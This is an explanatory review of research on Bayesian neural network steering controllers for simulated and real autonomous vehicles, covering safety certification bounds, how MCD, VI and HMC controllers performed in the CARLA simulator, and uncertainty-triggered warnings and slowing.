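The calculation divides the possible states into small boxes and works backwards from the goal, whose boxes have the value 1. If 95% of the posterior's weights send every point of a neighbouring box into the goal, that box has a value of 0.95, less a small allowance for noise. If 90% of the weights send every point of a box further away into boxes with values of at least 0.95, its value is at least $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. Repeating this for every box and time step gives a bound that holds for every starting point in a box, not only for simulated runs.

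Because the calculation assumes the worst case at each step, the bounds can be far below the actual success rate. The simulated rates in the table come from 100 runs of the learned model for each vehicle, with each run starting near the goal. The last two columns show the results after the team adjusted the controller to raise its bound.

| Vehicle | Simulated success | Lower bound | Simulated success, adjusted | Lower bound, adjusted |
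|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car in two dimensions | 1.000 | 0.786 | 1.000 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft | 1.000 | 0.668 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The paper also covers a simulated car with a 25-dimensional state, but only for a single time step. Longer calculations quickly become infeasible as dimensions are added, because the number of boxes of states grows exponentially. The extended version, *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on a puck with two position and two velocity coordinates. Its main model of the puck's motion had 50 hidden units, and certifying 50 time steps took about six hours on 90 logical processor cores. The method cannot certify a camera controller, because that would also require bounding every image that each box of states could produce.

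These certificates apply to the learned model of the vehicle, and only for the posterior that training produced. The calculation also draws new weights independently at every time step. If a real vehicle had more friction than the model predicts, the error would recur at every step and could add up in a way that independent draws do not represent. Wicker and colleagues mention one other method that certifies Bayesian controllers themselves, but it requires the vehicle's behaviour to be fully known and free of noise.

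### From the simulator to the road

Falconmore acknowledges that the "reality gap" between simulated and real driving could cause unexpected problems, and leaves tests on real driving data to future work. The sampling formula doesn't account for this gap. If the simulator's wet road reflects light differently from a real one, a million simulated runs will give a very precise estimate only for the simulated road. Decision confidence may also shift, as uncertainty did when Stocco and colleagues moved from the simulator to a small physical car.

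The formula also applies to real runs, so 738 independent drives round a real roundabout would give a guarantee about that roundabout. Measuring the gap between the simulator and the road would take fewer real drives. Researchers could drive the same scenario in both, record the greatest distance between the two paths, and repeat this for, say, 99 pairs of runs. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets limits by ranking past errors, then gives a limit for the next pair. If all the pairs come from the same mix of conditions, the next gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 is at most 5%. The method doesn't assume any particular distribution of errors.

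Call that distance $d$. The tester can now shrink the safe set by $d$ on every side and estimate safety in the simulator as before. A real run can leave the original safe set only if the simulated one leaves the smaller set or the gap is larger than $d$. Therefore

$$P(\text{real run unsafe}) \le P(\text{simulated run leaves the smaller set}) + 0.05$$

The 5% is an average over the possible sets of 99 pairs, so an unlucky set could give a distance that is too small. The real runs must also resemble future driving, so 99 runs in sunshine would not justify a limit for rain. The simulator has to be fairly accurate too. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If $d$ is larger than that, the smaller safe set is empty and the bound is useless.

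## How safely did the Bayesian controllers drive, and did warnings help?

Michelmore and colleagues ran two tests in the CARLA simulator. In one, the car took the first exit from a roundabout in several kinds of weather. In the other, it drove down a straight road towards a parked car. They tested three controllers, one each using Monte Carlo dropout (MCD), variational inference (VI) and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

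### Three controllers with shared visual layers

The team recorded the training data in CARLA, partly by steering the car themselves and partly by letting the simulator's autopilot drive. The autopilot needs no camera because it has access to the simulation's full state. Each recording paired a small greyscale image with a steering value from −1 (90 degrees left) to 1 (90 degrees right). The controllers chose among steering intervals 0.1 wide, or nine degrees, compared with a quarter of a degree in the 2018 study.

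All the training images came from clear weather at noon. Falconmore repeats this in the thesis when describing the driving experiments, but the thesis's general description of the dataset mentions a range of weather and light. The dropout controller's results in the rain fit better with training only on clear noon images.

Only the later layers of each controller were Bayesian. The MCD controller had dropout on its last three layers, at rates of 10%, 8% and 8% learned during training. The VI and HMC controllers had four Bayesian layers. MCD's visual features were trained together with its final layers, whereas VI was trained to steer using features taken from the MCD network.

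### The roundabout

Each run began about 10 metres from the entrance to the roundabout. The team drew boundaries on the road and counted a run as safe if the car stayed inside them. The conference paper's text gives scores for all weathers combined, and the thesis breaks them down:

| Controller | Clear | Afternoon | Rain | Average of the three | Reported overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
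| VI | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.910 | 0.91 |
| HMC | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.757 | 0.766 |
| MCD | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.580 | 0.58 |

The averages and Falconmore's remark that MCD did slightly better than HMC in the afternoon both confirm which scores belong to which controller. The averages also show that the overall scores give the three weathers roughly equal weight. HMC's average is 0.009 below its reported score. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 of that, so the team probably split the HMC runs slightly unequally or included some other weather.

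Few places have rain a third of the time, and the ranking depends on how often it rains. Let $r$ be the share of drives in the rain, and split the rest equally between clear weather and afternoon light. The overall scores are then

$$\text{MCD} = 0.87(1-r), \qquad \text{HMC} = 0.78(1-r) + 0.71r$$

MCD and HMC are equally safe on average when the share of rain, $r$, is about 0.11. Below that share, MCD is safer on average, even though it fails every time it rains. VI is safer than both at any share of rain, but MCD is safest in clear weather alone.

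The scores do not reflect how dangerous a failure was. When the VI controller failed, it mostly drifted into the centre lane of the roundabout. The HMC controller veered into the kerb and the side wall, which Falconmore considers worse.

MCD probably failed in the rain because its final layers had learned to steer from visual features as they appear in sunshine. The fixed layers that extract those features must still have picked out enough of the road, because VI used the same layers and completed 88% of its rainy runs. Michelmore and colleagues expect that retraining MCD in all weathers would restore its perfect score, and they suggest using low safety scores to identify where a controller needs more training data.

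They attribute HMC's poor score to the wide variance of its posterior. This explanation is incomplete, because the controller steers by the most likely interval, and with enough samples even a wide posterior gives the same choice for the same image. Either the controller drew too few samples per image to choose consistently, or its most likely interval was often wrong. The second is plausible, since Falconmore spent "countless hours" tuning HMC and found it very difficult to match the accuracy of the other two methods.

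Falconmore also mapped where on the turn the HMC controller was least certain. In both clear weather and rain, uncertainty was higher just before the car had to begin a manoeuvre than in the middle of one. This makes sense as a measure of difficulty, but it complicates a warning system, because the car would also be uncertain before turns it can handle.

### Warnings in front of a parked car

For the second test, the team placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and trained each controller on recordings of people driving safely in the same scenario. On the familiar road in clear weather, all three controllers scored 1.00 without warnings. Over a broader set of runs, their scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.465.

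The team then added a warning system. For each image, it estimates decision confidence and mutual information from the same set of sampled networks, and then responds as follows:

| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake and tell the operator to take over |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
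| 0.7 or more | 0.45 or less | Carry on |

The third row gives an early warning. If each sampled network is certain of its own answer and the networks split between two steering intervals, mutual information (calculated with natural logarithms) exceeds 0.45 once fewer than about 83% of them agree, well before confidence falls to 0.7. Mutual information can also rise when the networks disagree too little to lower confidence at all.

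Whether the system can tell these levels apart depends on the number of samples. If 65 of 100 sampled networks agree with the command, the estimated confidence is 0.65, which calls for slowing down and alerting the operator. At 95% confidence, the sampling bound gives a margin of

$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 100}} \approx 0.14$$

so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.79. That range includes emergency braking at one end and carrying on at the other. A standard binomial interval, which is tighter, still runs from about 0.55 to 0.74. In practice the system would get another image a moment later, and a real danger should produce a series of low readings. But the system reacts to each image separately, so a single unlucky sample can make the car brake.

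Falconmore reports that the uncertainty calculation adds only microseconds to the controller's running time. The fixed layers help because the system runs them only once per image, however many sets of final layers it samples.

The team demonstrated the full system with the VI controller. On an unfamiliar road, the controller scored 0.00 without warnings and 0.90 with them, each with a margin of 0.05. On the familiar road, it still scored 1.00, with no requests for the operator to take over. This is the strongest result in either Oxford paper because it shows that acting on uncertainty, not just measuring it, can prevent collisions.

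A car that stops in front of an obstacle counts as safe, and the most serious warning makes the car stop, so the controller could score 0.90 without having learned to avoid the parked car. The test also doesn't show how the system behaves on an unfamiliar road with nothing in the way. A system that brakes whenever the scenery is new would also stop before the obstacle and would not intervene on the familiar road. To find out whether the obstacle or the new scenery triggered the stops, the team would have had to run the VI controller on the unfamiliar road without the parked car and count how often it stopped.

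Another weakness is how the thresholds were chosen. Michelmore and colleagues report that they first ran the controllers without warnings, observed how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle, and then set thresholds that would stop the car at a similar peak. The 0.90 therefore applies to a system tuned on the same kind of encounter it was tested on, and a cyclist or a fallen tree might produce a smaller peak.

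The warnings also came fairly late. For the HMC controller they began about 20 metres before the collision, and in clear noon weather most came at around 17 metres. A car at 30 km/h covers 17 metres in about two seconds. Automatic brakes would have plenty of room, since they need about 5 metres to stop the car on a dry road, but an operator who has been looking elsewhere would have very little time to react.

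### A real car that slows when uncertain

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a full-sized driverless racing car from a student competition in which traffic cones mark the track. Separate programs located the cones and planned the path, so the car was not an end-to-end system. A neural network classified the road ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right, and its uncertainty determined how much of the planned speed the car could use.

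The team used a random-set network, which can assign belief to groups of classes as well as to single ones. It might, for example, put 0.6 on "left-medium" and 0.4 on the pair "left-medium or left-hard". To get ordinary probabilities, one divides the belief in each group equally among its members, which here gives 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy of these probabilities then controls the speed:

| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
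|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Stop |

These thresholds must be in bits, because the entropy of seven classes cannot exceed 1.95 with natural logarithms. In bits the maximum is 2.81. An entropy of 2.2 bits is equivalent to an even choice among 4.6 classes, so the car keeps its full speed until the network is very unsure which class fits the road ahead. It stops only when the uncertainty is equivalent to six equally likely classes out of seven.

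Even with such high thresholds, the car slowed often. On a regular track, it followed the planned speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed briefly in the more complex turns and almost stopped several times in the last half-minute. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for long stretches. Manchingal and colleagues interpret this as trading speed for safety where the network is least certain. They report only speeds, not how often the car left the track with and without the adjustment, so the study shows that the mechanism works on a real vehicle but not that it prevents accidents.

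The random-set network classified 75.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. Its lead over the ordinary network was 14 of the 184 test images. The Bayesian network used a method called the Laplace bridge, so its poor result is weak evidence about MCD, VI or HMC.

Slowing down also has a drawback that the CARLA safety scores don't measure. When Sima and colleagues had their planner take a cautious path in response to alarms, the overall driving score fell further as the alarm detected more real failures.

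### Choosing between MCD, VI and HMC

Falconmore concludes from the CARLA experiments that Monte Carlo dropout may understate uncertainty too much for real-time collision avoidance, and that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the best uncertainty estimates but is too inefficient for more than small datasets. Falconmore therefore recommends variational inference as a compromise.

The experiments support this only weakly. The team tested one roundabout and one kind of obstacle, and the controllers differed in their number of Bayesian layers as well as in their inference method. The team doesn't report repeating the training from different random starting points, so MCD's collapse in the rain could be a fault of one network. The roundabout scores also measure how well each controller drove, not how well its uncertainty matched its mistakes, so VI could drive best in the rain and still give poor warnings.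 The improvement from 0.00 to 0.90 does involve VI's uncertainty, but the team reports no before-and-after comparison for MCD or HMC.

Later work complicates the case for HMC, which in theory is the ideal that the other methods approximate, because it samples from the true posterior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that an HMC network can be much less accurate than a conventionally trained one when the inputs change. On ordinary test photographs, the HMC network was over five percentage points more accurate, but on heavily pixelated versions it scored 44% against the conventional network's 69%.

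Their explanation starts with a pixel that is black, and so has the value 0, in every training image. The weight attached to it is always multiplied by 0 and has no effect on how well the network fits the data. If the prior treats that weight $w_i$ as independent of the others, Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged:

$$p(w_i \mid D) = p(w_i)$$

HMC therefore draws the weight at random from the prior. If the pixel lights up in a new image, the random weight affects the network's output. Conventional training avoids this because its penalty on large weights pushes a weight that does nothing towards 0. The same problem arises with any combination of inputs that stays constant in the training data.

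In the CARLA controllers, fixed layers separate the pixels from the Bayesian weights, but Izmailov and colleagues note that units inside a network can cause the same problem. Suppose that 25 visual features are zero in all the sunny training images, and that rain raises each to 1. If the prior gives their weights a standard deviation of 1, they add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25} = 5$ to the inputs of the next layer. The sampled networks would then disagree strongly, which is useful for a warning system but makes the steering worse.

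This could explain part of HMC's decline from 0.83 in clear weather to 0.71 in rain. It can't explain why HMC did worst of the three in clear weather, where the inputs had not changed. MCD's result also doesn't fit the theory well. Izmailov and colleagues argue that MCD, VI and deep ensembles hold up better under such changes, in MCD's case because it stays close to conventional training, yet only MCD failed completely in the rain.

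Their study also supports Falconmore's complaint about the amount of computation required. Even with small networks, the HMC experiments took several hours on eight data-centre graphics processors. The researchers reduced but did not eliminate the accuracy problem by using a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data hardly vary.

A method with low accuracy may still give good warnings, however. *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) compares HMC with two forms of VI on telescope images, and HMC was still the most reliable at detecting images from a different dataset. HMC may therefore be good at recognising unfamiliar conditions even if it steers poorly in them, which fits the thesis's view of its uncertainty estimates.

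The evidence on VI is less favourable than the thesis suggests. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) credits VI with growing less certain where data are sparse, but also cites large evaluations in which VI networks often became overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine methods on recordings of sleeping rodents, including recordings from other laboratories and another species. The table gives the AUC of each method's entropy for telling unfamiliar recordings from familiar ones, in two network designs:

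| Method | AUC, first design | AUC, second design |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Mean-field VI | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble of 10 weight-averaged networks | 0.83 | 0.85 |

VI was no better than a single network at recognising unfamiliar recordings, although it classified them slightly more accurately on average. The same may have happened at the roundabout, where VI drove best in new weather. Sørensen and colleagues also tried a method that is Bayesian only in the last layer, and its results matched a single network's to the precision they report. The CARLA controllers had more room for disagreement because they had three or four Bayesian layers, but the result is still a reason to be wary of keeping most of a network fixed.

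The study did not include MCD or HMC. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent driving evidence for MCD in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They trained simulated cars that receive the positions and speeds of other vehicles instead of camera images. To measure uncertainty, they used only five dropout passes and combined the mutual information between possible actions with the spread in the network's estimates of how well the drive would go. The most uncertain cars collided, left the road or failed to finish 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain ones.

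That is a strong relationship, but failures were rare. In the main test, at most about 3.6% of the cars failed in any of these ways. If the same rate applies here, then even if every failure fell in the most uncertain tenth, at most 36% of that tenth failed, and an alarm for it would be false at least 64% of the time. Marvi and colleagues use the uncertainty for training instead of alarms. They reward half the cars for making their neighbours uncertain, so the others get practice in difficult situations. On a different driving dataset, this raised the share of drives that reached their goal without a collision from 98.0% to 99.1%.

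MCD can evidently rank situations by difficulty even if it understates uncertainty. The ranking matters more for a warning system, since a lower threshold can compensate for readings that are consistently too low. Michelmore and colleagues give only one set of thresholds, 0.6 and 0.7 for confidence and 0.45 for mutual information. Using these thresholds for all three controllers would put MCD at a disadvantage if its sampled networks agree more often than those of the other methods.
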